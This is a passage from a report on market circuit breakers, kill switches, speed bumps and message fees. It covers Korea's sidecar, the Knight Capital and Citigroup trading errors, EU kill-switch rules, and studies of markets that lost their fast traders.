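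By 25 November 2026, the sidecar had tripped 62 times that year on KOSPI, compared with 60 times in the previous 24 years combined, according to Edaily's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피* (2026). Edaily reported sell-side sidecars on both KOSPI and the smaller Kosdaq market on 4 December. At five minutes each, the 62 pauses still add up to just over five hours, less than one full trading day.

Often the sidecar pause didn't stop the fall. On both 28 and 29 July, a halt of the whole market followed a sidecar. According to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026), Kosdaq went through the same sequence on 15 October, then rebounded so sharply the next day that it triggered a sidecar for buy orders. Korea's full halt is also much more intrusive. On 26 June it stopped KOSPI for 20 minutes after a fall of more than 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator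 issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

Critics told Lee that orders build up during the five-minute pause and arrive in a rush afterwards, and that traders hurry to place orders as the market nears the threshold. Im (2026) adds in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the present rules date from 2001, before high-frequency trading became common, and can't distinguish a real disruption from a temporary gap between futures and share prices. The United States introduced its own sidecar in 1988 and scrapped it in 1999 after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with how prices are set.

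The sidecar may still achieve its narrower purpose. If investors want to sell because they think shares are overpriced, prices will fall with or without programs, so the useful comparison would be with how the same day would have gone without the sidecar. That would also be the most direct measure of what a market loses when people can keep trading but programs can't. But the sidecar trips only on days with sharp price moves, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the missing programs with the effect of whatever caused those moves.

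### What makes a pause cheap

The best evidence on circuit breaker design concerns the length of the pause. Clapham and colleagues compared Xetra's two-minute interruptions with Madrid's five-minute ones and found that shorter pauses and narrower price ranges did more to calm trading and preserve liquidity. Interruptions that followed market-wide events worked less well than those confined to one stock. The two exchanges also differ in other ways, and on Nasdaq the longer halts had milder aftereffects. Still, the finding on length fits the magnet effect, in which the harm comes from being unable to sell for a long time.

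Everyone needs to know that a pause has begun and roughly when it will end. A buyer can then wait for the auction, as in Chicago's five-second pause in 2010, whereas an open-ended stop gives the buyer a reason to leave. Publishing the exact trigger mattered less. Madrid disclosed its thresholds and Xetra kept them secret, with no measurable difference in how well the pauses worked, possibly because traders could estimate Xetra's limits from past trades.

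Exchanges also need to practice ending a halt. The US data systems that connect the exchanges run four tests a year of a market-wide halt, and each exchange must join at least two. In 2019, while preparing the first test of how to open on the day after a 20% fall, the exchanges found that their plans differed. They also found that the system that publishes prices would have rejected some official closing prices after such a fall, because it treated them as trades made during a halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four halts, although none of those halts reached the 20% level.

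After reviewing the March 2020 halts, a task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms also recommended that index futures reopen before shares, and CME adopted the change. Since October 2020, index futures have resumed trading ten minutes into a 7% or 13% halt, five minutes before shares can. This gives market makers in hundreds of stocks a futures price to work from before they have to quote their own prices.

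## Kill switches that disconnect one firm

Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch stops only one firm or program while the rest of the market keeps trading. It cancels the firm's orders waiting in the order book and blocks new ones. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade body FIA, treats the switch as a last resort when ordinary limits on order size and price have failed.

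Trading firms, brokers and exchanges can each have a kill switch. A trading firm can turn off one program and leave the others running, and FIA suggests that both the trader and the risk staff should be able to do this. A broker can cut off one client, who should not be able to override the decision. An exchange can cancel all of one member's orders, but only those on its own book. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to have this power for cases such as when a member's own systems can no longer delete its orders.

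Exchanges also offer an automatic version called cancel-on-disconnect. If a firm's connection drops, the exchange tries to cancel every order sent through that connection and leaves orders from the firm's other connections in place. Without this service, the firm's old quotes stay live and it may be unable to change them. Suppose a disconnected market maker has a standing offer to buy 400 shares at $19.99 when bad news cuts the stock's value to $19.50. If someone sells it the shares at the old price, it loses $196.

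### What a switch leaves behind

A kill switch can't undo completed trades. Suppose a market maker buys $10 million of shares in an index fund and starts selling index futures to offset the risk, but the switch trips when the firm has sold only $4 million of futures. The firm is left with $6 million of exposure it never meant to keep, and a 2% fall in the market would cost it $120,000. If the switch had tripped before the purchase or after the last futures sale, the same fall would have cost it almost nothing.

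If the firm handles orders for clients, those clients also lose their route to the market. They have to wait unless they have a second broker who can take their orders.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker and market maker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, for itself and its customers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran out of control for 45 minutes.

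The fault began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

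Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one else checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order.

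Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, could not stop orders, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for shutting down the router, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg on them, so they began to malfunction like the eighth. Undoing the latest change is a natural response to a software fault, but it helps only if the earlier version is safe to run. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

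When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other stocks that it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The two sides nearly offset each other, so a general rise or fall in the market would have made little difference. Most of the loss probably came from trading at bad prices and then reversing the trades.

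Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported that Knight also took a $143 million charge for the damage to its brand and competitive position. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

Circuit breakers did not help because most prices had not moved far enough, according to *File No. 4-652; SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), a letter from the Industry Working Group of exchanges and trading firms. In 37 stocks, the price did change by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But a program can lose a large sum across 154 stocks without pushing most of them to a price limit.

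The letter proposed that exchanges track each firm's exposure, warn the firm as it neared a preset limit, and disconnect it if it went over. Trading would resume only after an authorised person at the firm had confirmed by voice that it was ready. Exchanges would calculate exposure by adding up the value of the firm's position in each stock, whether it owned the shares or owed them. Knight's exposure would have reached $6.65 billion by this measure, but only $350 million if what it owed were subtracted from what it owned. Each exchange sees only its own trades, so the group also suggested studying a combined control at the clearing house, which handles trades from all of them.

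### How the market managed without Knight

Knight asked other firms to send their orders elsewhere. Citadel, a rival market maker, saw a surge in orders that day, according to the news report *Several financial firms have stopped trading with Knight Capital*. The retail brokers TD Ameritrade and Scottrade also moved their customers' orders to other firms. On 3 August they said they had resumed sending orders to Knight, but Vanguard and Fidelity were still staying away, according to InvestmentNews' *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*.

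Knight also had formal duties as a market maker on the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange gave them to Getco, another market maker, and planned to return them to Knight on 13 August. Getco had put money into Knight's rescue, and the two companies merged the following year.

Knight was easy to replace because several large firms already did the same work. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) named UBS, Citibank and Citadel as the other major firms executing trades for retail brokers. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that Knight's trading volume fell by just over a third. If rivals took all of that business, they gained roughly 3% of US share trading. The figure may be lower, because several private trading venues run by other firms also lost volume that August.

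Customers may still have received worse prices while Knight was impaired, and a record of where their orders went can't show whether they did. Knight's rivals were also working normally. If they and Knight had all used the same faulty software, TD Ameritrade would have had no better firm to send its orders to.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup had many of the controls that Knight lacked. Those controls stopped most of a mistaken order, but the rest was large enough to do damage. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

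According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

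The trader checked the size in a third field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks with one click. A final box correctly showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The table shows how the order moved through Citigroup's systems.

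| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

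The program was spreading its sales over the day, so most of the last $24.6 billion had not yet reached the market. In just under 14 minutes Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

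The most important missing control was a hard limit on the value of a whole basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used since 2013. In London, the hard limit was $2 billion per stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could approach $700 billion without breaching it. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the market volatility of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

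The staff responsible for monitoring also missed the error. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, they called other desks and checked the newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). That team raised the problem by e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after it was over.

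It was the trader who stopped the order. At 9:07 a risk screen showed that Citigroup had sold far more than it should have, and after several attempts the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. Cancelling did not undo the $1.4 billion of sales already made. The original trade was meant to reduce Citigroup's risk, but those sales had created a much larger risk in the opposite direction.

### Who must be able to stop a program

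The US Market Access Rule, which dates from November 2010, was already in force when Knight failed. It makes brokers responsible for the orders they and their customers send to the market. Brokers must have controls that block mistaken or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

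The rule does not specifically require a kill switch. Knight's attempt to comply with it shows how little a review can achieve. Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice this mistake.

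The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every venue. The firm must also know which program and which trader or client each order came from.

The regulation also requires that compliance staff either have direct access to the switch or can always reach someone who does. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to contact the staff who monitor trading. After a preset number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on.

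ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a mix of switches and procedures instead of one physical button, provided that a single decision can withdraw all the firm's orders or any subset of them. The firm must also have a policy for using the switch, another way to manage the positions left behind, and the ability to shut down without causing disorder in the market. It must test these arrangements every year. The Bank of England is considering whether to require kill switches for AI as well, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* (2026).

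The UK kept the EU standard, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten trading firms were meeting it. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for each control, or who was allowed to operate each algorithm. Compliance staff at some firms poorly understood how the controls worked, and some firms' tests covered too few market scenarios.

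The published findings do not assess kill switches separately, but these gaps could delay any shutdown. A compliance officer who doesn't know who operates a program will lose time finding out, and Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), two firms had to give formal attestations to ensure they made progress.

### Can a kill switch spread the damage?

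After Knight, regulators' calls for kill switches met resistance. *Risk.net*'s *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns* reported concern in the industry that shutting down rogue algorithms could backfire. One way this could happen is that a switch stops a firm before it finishes hedging. The market maker in the earlier example still has $6 million of unwanted exposure, and if the market falls far enough, its losses may pass to its broker or clearing firm. Its quotes also disappear from every stock it trades. If several firms' switches trip within minutes of each other, they will all later need to sell or hedge their remaining positions, possibly at the same time.

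A kill switch could still let a disconnected firm place orders that reduce its risk. FIA's guidelines allow for this, but the switch has to be able to identify those orders. The market maker needs to sell another $6 million of futures. The futures exchange can see only that the firm has already sold $4 million, so the hedge looks like a bigger bet in the same direction. The firm can also see the fund shares it is hedging, as can a clearing firm that handles both markets. A switch at either firm can let the hedge through, while one at the exchange would probably block it.

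A firm can also switch off only the faulty program and keep its hedging program running, but staff must know which program is at fault. Knight's staff did not, and the account they were watching combined positions from several sources. Stopping the whole router would have interrupted at least 1% of US share trading, but staff could have done it without first identifying the faulty program.

FIA also recommends that exchanges warn authorised users of the consequences before they activate a kill switch. A warning is useful if it tells the user which positions will be left open. People can easily click through a warning that lacks this information, as Citigroup's list of 711 warnings shows.

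At both Knight and Citigroup, the malfunction created the unwanted positions and kept adding to them for as long as it continued. Stopping it earlier would have reduced both the loss and the positions left to unwind. The objection is stronger when a switch cuts off a healthy firm by mistake, because the firm loses its hedges and there was no malfunction to stop. Cancel-on-disconnect can do this whenever a network connection fails. FIA therefore wants the service to be optional, so that each firm can decide whether it is more dangerous to leave its orders in the market or to lose them all at once.

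## Speed bumps, message fees and other brakes

Trading halts and kill switches stop programs outright. Exchanges and regulators have also let programs keep running but limited how fast, how often or at what price they can trade. These milder limits help show what a single activity is worth, because most other trading continues as before.

### Program trading after the 1987 crash

For nearly twenty years, the New York Stock Exchange restricted index arbitrage, the trading that links index futures to the underlying shares. The SEC approved the restriction, Rule 80A, in April 1988 as part of the response to the October 1987 crash. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), the restriction originally applied when the Dow Jones index had moved 50 points from its previous close. CBOE's *NYSE Rule 80A* (2007) adds that it ended once the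 index was back within 25 points of that close.

After share prices plunged on 13 October 1989, the exchange proposed that firms carry out index arbitrage only in a "stabilizing manner" when markets were volatile. Most of the comment letters asked the SEC to reject the idea, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*, but the rule eventually included such a test. On a day of falling prices, an arbitrage program could sell a share only at a price that did not extend the fall. If the share had just fallen from $40.25 to $40.00, the program had to wait for a buyer willing to pay more than $40.00.

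Waiting can ruin an arbitrage trade, because the profit depends on buying and selling at almost the same moment. A trader whose program bought cheap futures but could not sell the shares would be stuck with an unwanted risk, and so had a reason not to buy the futures. This left fewer buyers for anyone selling futures. In 1999 the SEC warned that the restrictions "may tend to disconnect the securities and futures markets" and impose unnecessary costs.

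The restrictions took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, more than once per trading day on average. The exchange attributed the increase to volatility, but the fixed 50-point trigger also became easier to reach as the Dow rose, because 50 points fell from about 1.4% of the index in 1993 to about 0.6% in 1998. In February 1999 the exchange changed the trigger to 2%, and the restrictions took effect once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

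The exchange dropped the rule in 2007. It argued in its filing that the restrictions did not affect volatility, and that they singled out index arbitrage when many other strategies could move prices just as much. The filing contains no measurements to support the claim about volatility, but the SEC had already questioned singling out index arbitrage.

### One race, four sets of rules

Speed bumps are meant to protect market makers from what traders call sniping. For example, a market maker is offering 400 shares at $20.01 when a jump in index futures raises the stock's value to $20.06. The market maker sends a cancellation, which takes 30 microseconds to reach the exchange. Another trader's program reacts to the same jump by sending a buy order, which takes 25 microseconds. The trader gets the 400 shares for $20 less than they are now worth, and the market maker loses that $20.

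The table shows how different delays would change the outcome. All times are in microseconds after the news, and the travel times are invented.

| Rule | Old quote disappears | Trader's order takes effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 30 | 25 | The trader gains $20 |
| 350 for every message | 380 | 375 | The trader gains $20 |
| 350 for every message, but the exchange itself reprices the quote | 200 | 375 | The trader misses the old price |
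| 1,000 to 3,000, with cancellations exempt | 30 | 1,025 to 3,025 | The trader misses the old price |

An equal delay for everyone does not change who trades first. IEX's 350-microsecond delay protects market makers because IEX also offers pegged orders, which it reprices without the delay when the best prices on other exchanges change. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) notes that pegged orders are hidden from other traders, and that hidden orders accounted for about 80% of trading on IEX. So although IEX delays all incoming orders, much of its trading can benefit from this exemption for repricing.

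IEX has since designed an options exchange with a similar delay. According to Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options*, its software detects when prices on different exchanges are out of line and speeds up the repricing of quotes at those moments. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, challenged the SEC's approval of the exchange before the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. The court upheld the approval in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reported that the court found substantial evidence that sniping harms the options market. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that the ruling cleared the way for a launch later in the year.

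### TSX Alpha's exempt orders

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced the design in the table's last row on 21 September 2015. It delayed most incoming messages by a random one to three milliseconds. For a higher fee, market makers could post and cancel large quotes without the delay. These quotes usually had to be for at least 500 or 700 shares.

The exemption protected market makers from snipers, but it also let them avoid large investors. Suppose a fund wants 3,000 shares when Alpha and two other exchanges each show 1,000 for sale at $20.01. The fund's software sends an order to all three at once. The orders at the other two exchanges trade immediately, while Alpha delays the third. Alpha's market makers see those trades, infer that someone is buying in bulk, and cancel their offers. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that traders could get 85% of the shares Alpha displayed at the best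 price before the change, and 34% afterwards. On those averages, the fund receives about 340 of Alpha's 1,000 shares instead of 850.

The study covered 232 large Canadian stocks over the six months before and after the change. Losses to better-informed traders, which economists call adverse selection, fell from 2.94 to 2.13 cents a share for Alpha's market makers. On the other exchanges they rose from 3.48 to 3.74 cents. Market makers there received a larger share of the big, costly orders and widened their spreads. The average spread across the market rose from 3.47 to 3.76 cents.

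Alpha's market makers had little reason to use their savings to offer better prices. Under the exemption, they get a warning only if a trade happens somewhere else first. A market maker alone at the best price gets the order first, so it has no warning. After the change, Alpha matched the best price in the market only 36% of the time, down from 60%.

Alpha changed its fees on the same day, so the researchers compared it with CX-2, an exchange with almost the same fees and no delay. The two exchanges performed differently only when exempt orders were present on Alpha, which is good evidence that the delay and its exemption caused the cancellations.

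The effect on the whole market is less certain. A study listed on the Bank of Canada's *G1* (2018) page found no evidence that Alpha's redesign affected market-wide trading costs. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence on speed bumps mixed.

In 2023 Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay, according to TSX (2023). A fixed delay is easier for large investors to handle, because they can send their order to Alpha a millisecond before their other orders so that they all take effect together.

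### Why message fees hurt in Canada but not in Oslo

Regulators can also slow trading programs by charging for messages. IIROC, which supervised Canadian trading, had recovered the cost of its surveillance by charging firms according to their number of trades. On 1 April 2012, it began to count every order and cancellation as well. High-frequency traders' daily messages fell by about 20%, according to *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019).

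Trading became more expensive. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that trades, quotes and cancellations across the market fell by 30% and spreads rose by 9%. In that version of the study, institutions paid more for immediate trades but private investors did not. According to *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018), a later version found higher costs for private investors too and traced the wider spreads to high-frequency market makers pulling back.

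The simplified dealer model from the start of the report shows why a message fee widens spreads. There, a market maker broke even with a half-spread of *s* = *pJ*, where *p* was the fraction of trades in which it was caught with an old price and *J* was the size of the price move. If it now sends *m* messages for each trade of *q* shares, and pays a fee *f* per message, it breaks even when

*s* = *pJ* + *mf*/*q*.

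With *p* at 10% and *J* at 10 cents, the half-spread without a fee is 1 cent. Suppose the firm sends 50 messages for each trade of 200 shares and pays 0.4 cents per message. The fee adds 0.1 cents per share to the half-spread, so the full spread rises from 2 cents to 2.2. The firm could save money by updating its quotes less often, but it would get caught with stale quotes more often. If *p* rose by one percentage point, to 11%, the extra losses would equal the whole fee.

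The Oslo Stock Exchange introduced a more selective fee on 1 September 2012. A firm paid 0.05 kroner for each message beyond 70 per executed order, calculated monthly. Orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second did not count towards the limit, and neither did changes that improved an order's price or size.

A firm with 1,000 executed orders in a month could send 70,000 counted messages for free. If it sent 100,000 messages and they all counted, it would owe 1,500 kroner. But if 60,000 of them were exempt, only 40,000 would count and it would owe nothing.

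The exemptions favour market makers. When a stock's value rises, a market maker raises both its buying and selling prices. The higher buying price is an improvement, so it doesn't count. The higher selling price counts only if it replaces an order less than a second old. A program that exploits price gaps between exchanges by sending and cancelling orders within a fraction of a second gets neither exemption.

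Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks with many orders per trade to stocks with few, in May and September 2012. They found no significant effect on spreads, depth or volatility, and trading did not noticeably move to rival exchanges. But the most active firms did respond. Some had sent more than 1,000 orders per trade in a stock in May, and firms with high ratios that month had much lower ones in September.

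The comparison covers only one month on each side, so it could have missed a small effect. The fee also affected relatively few firms, since the average stock had about 17 orders per trade even before the fee began. A weak fee would do little harm whether or not the exchange had designed it well.

Italy's experience suggests that the exemptions also mattered. Its limit of 100 orders per trade was looser than Oslo's, but it applied daily and had no exemptions for long-lasting or price-improving orders. Spreads rose by 15% when the fee began, according to research that Jørgensen and colleagues cite. Canada's fee had no such exemptions either, and firms initially did not know how much they would owe at the end of the month, which gave market makers another reason to widen their spreads.

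### When rain made trading cheaper

Some fast trading raises costs for everyone else, and bad weather between Chicago and New York made it possible to measure this. In 2011 and 2012, a few firms sent futures prices from Chicago to New York by microwave, which was about two milliseconds faster than fibre-optic cable. Heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route disrupted the signal, so the firms' programs automatically switched to cable and lost their speed advantage.

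Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that when microwave links failed, adverse selection fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%. Market makers without links had less reason to worry about trading with someone who had seen the futures price first. The fast firms also used their links to update their own quotes, but the harm from sniping outweighed that benefit.

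In an earlier version of the work, Shkilko and Sokolov (2016) combined readings from 83 weather stations with trading in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds, in 15-minute intervals. About a tenth of the intervals had very heavy rain or snow, and these episodes lasted 49 minutes on average. To check that bad weather was not simply affecting traders' moods, the researchers repeated the analysis using only precipitation in Ohio, which all the networks crossed but where few financial firms were based, and the results held.

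*Every cloud has a silver lining* (2017), a slide presentation of the study, also reports 17.8% fewer trades and 5.8% lower volatility. Many of the missing trades were probably snipes. The market had become cheaper to use, so counting trades alone would misleadingly make the loss of the links look harmful.

In the winter of 2012–13, a microwave company began selling futures prices to anyone who subscribed, and its competitors followed. Trading costs then fell, trading volume across the 100 funds rose, and rain no longer had any measurable effect on costs. Other changes in the market could account for the shifts in costs and volume, but the disappearance of the rain effect is hard to explain any other way. Sharing the fast data brought similar gains to cutting it off, so the harm had come from a few firms' speed advantage rather than from fast data itself.

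### The price of a race in London

Ordinary exchange data omit the losers of a race, because an order that arrives too late never appears in the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts. These records show when several firms tried to trade on or cancel the same quote.

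The average stock among Britain's 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of them.

The researchers estimate that racing acts like a tax of about half a basis point on other trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. The average trader paid a spread of just over 3 basis points, so eliminating the races would lower that cost by about 17%. If the same rate applied to share markets worldwide, the tax would come to about $5 billion a year.

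Most of the $5 billion is a transfer from investors to fast traders, and the researchers did not measure how much of it firms waste on cables, microwave links and engineers to win the races. The waste could be large, because a firm has reason to keep spending on speed as long as the extra races it wins are worth more than they cost.

### Frequent batch auctions

In 2015, Budish and two colleagues proposed ending the races with frequent batch auctions. They blamed the races on exchanges treating time as continuous and handling orders one at a time, so that one firm has to be first even when several react to the same news at almost the same instant. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, treats them all as simultaneous, and matches them at a single price.

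In the earlier race, the trader's order arrived 5 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation. With an auction every tenth of a second, that lead matters only if an auction falls within those 5 microseconds, because otherwise the market maker has time to cancel. For news that arrives at a random moment, the chance of this is 1 in 20,000.

Even when an old quote remains in the auction, a fast trader still has to outbid others for it. If several traders want the 400 shares offered at $20.01, and all know they are worth $20.06, the highest bidder gets them. Competition pushes the price towards $20.06, so the market maker keeps most of the $20 it would have lost by selling at $20.01.

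The average investor would wait about a twentieth of a second longer, which a person would hardly notice. Taiwan's periodic auctions were at least five seconds apart, so they are a poor guide to intervals this short. The 17% saving is an estimate based on existing races, and a real auction market might bring other costs. If only one exchange adopted auctions, races would continue on its rivals.

Other economists favour the opposite approach. Under a proposal by Kyle and Lee, traders would buy or sell gradually at a chosen rate, so the exchange itself would spread out large orders. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* notes that such redesigns would require an overhaul of trading systems, whereas a speed bump is easy to add. This helps explain why exchanges have widely adopted speed bumps despite the mixed evidence for them.

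### Slowing the right function

The cost of throttling automated trading depends on which function the brake slows. Slowing market making widens spreads, but slowing sniping can leave the market better off, as it did when rain cut the microwave links that snipers used.

It is hard to slow sniping alone by restricting particular firms, because the firms that race to trade against standing quotes often post quotes too. In London, the six most active firms did about 80% of the buying and selling against standing quotes in races, but they had also posted about 42% of the quotes that traders hit. Removing those firms would end much of the sniping but also remove many of the quotes.

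An exchange can instead apply a brake to particular actions, if it can tell them apart. In setting its fee, the Oslo exchange judged whether an order was useful to others by whether it stayed in the book and whether it improved the price. Alpha's delay slowed pension funds as well as fast traders targeting outdated quotes, and it let market makers cancel their orders before either group could trade.

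## Markets that lost their fast traders

A few times, a market has stayed open while its fast traders lost their speed, their connection or their permission to trade. These cases most closely resemble withdrawing an embedded AI system, because everyone else could keep trading, but only with the traders who remained. Two were caused by technical failures, one in Germany and one at the exchange group Euronext. In China and India, the authorities restricted fast traders deliberately.

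### A slow morning in Frankfurt

In *The Impact of High-Frequency Trading on Modern Securities Markets*, Clapham, Haferkorn and Zimmermann (2023) studied a day when high-frequency firms' fast connections to a major exchange failed. The firms could still send orders over slower lines, so they lost speed but not necessarily access.

The researchers examined the first hour of trading on that day and on four ordinary days. They compared the stocks of Germany's 30 largest listed companies, traded on Xetra, with those of large French companies, traded in Paris. Subtracting the change in the French stocks from the change in the German ones removes the effect of news that moved both markets. The table shows Clapham and colleagues' results from matching the German stocks with an equal number of French ones.

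| Average per German stock | Ordinary morning | Change due to the failure | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4.9 basis points | +21% | Yes |
| Depth within 10 basis points of the midpoint | €814,000 | −25% | Yes |
| Value on offer at the best prices | €101,000 | −9% | No |
| Volatility of trade prices within a minute | 2.1 basis points | +16% | Yes |
| Trades per minute | 11 | −8% | No |
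| Value traded per minute | €177,000 | +4% | No |
| Orders sent per minute | 181 | −3% | No |

Each trade became more expensive. The spread widened by about one basis point, and a quarter of the depth near the current price disappeared. The number of trades hardly changed, so trade counts alone would not have revealed the failure.

The number of orders also hardly changed, which suggests that many of the fast firms kept quoting over the slower lines. If so, the study measures the value of their speed rather than the value of the firms themselves. In the simplified dealer model, where the half-spread is *s* = *pJ*, the spread would widen by 21% if market makers got caught with an old price in 12.1% of trades instead of 10%.

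Spreads rose more for smaller companies, by 1.34 basis points for the smallest third of the German stocks and 0.55 for the largest third. Even the smallest companies were worth billions of euros, so the study can't show what would happen to stocks that few people trade.

The estimates use nearly 18,000 one-minute observations, but these come from only five mornings and a single failure. If German news had unsettled traders that day without affecting French companies, the effect would have looked much like that of losing the fast connections.

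### The market makers locked out of Euronext

On 3 May 2023, a configuration fault at a large European exchange stopped its registered market makers from sending orders through the dedicated connection that its market-making scheme requires. According to FIA EPTA's *Markets Without Market Makers* (2024), the fault began when the market opened and lasted about 80 minutes. Pugh identifies the exchange as Euronext in *Markets without makers*.

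FIA EPTA, the trade association of firms like those locked out, used the results to lobby for "appropriately tailored" capital requirements for such firms in *New paper highlights the role of liquidity providers in efficient markets* (2024). It therefore had a reason to want a large effect, although its method is simple and includes a useful check.

It used recorded prices for the 600 European companies in the STOXX 600 index to compare that morning with the previous 30 days. The table gives the spread for orders of different sizes. The usual spreads are worked back from the increases the association reported.

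| Order | Usual spread | Spread during the fault | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the best prices, whatever the size | 7.8 basis points | 8.9 | 14% |
| €5,000 | 8.2 | 9.9 | 21% |
| €10,000 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 35% |

The quantity on offer at the best prices fell below two thirds of its usual level, so larger orders had to trade partly at worse prices, like the fund's order for 1,000 shares in the invented example. Someone buying €10,000 of shares paid about €1.60 more than usual.

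A separate part of the same exchange, where the fault did not affect market makers, provides a check. Spreads and depth there were normal, so general nervousness that morning is an unlikely explanation. The association does not report how much these measures usually vary from day to day, which would help in judging the 14% figure.

Some investors moved to other trading venues. Depth in the affected stocks stayed normal on Cboe's European venue, the largest rival, though FIA EPTA saw some effect on spreads there. When Xetra paused for auctions, trading on its rivals almost stopped. The outcomes probably differed because Euronext was still open, so market makers on other venues could still see its prices.

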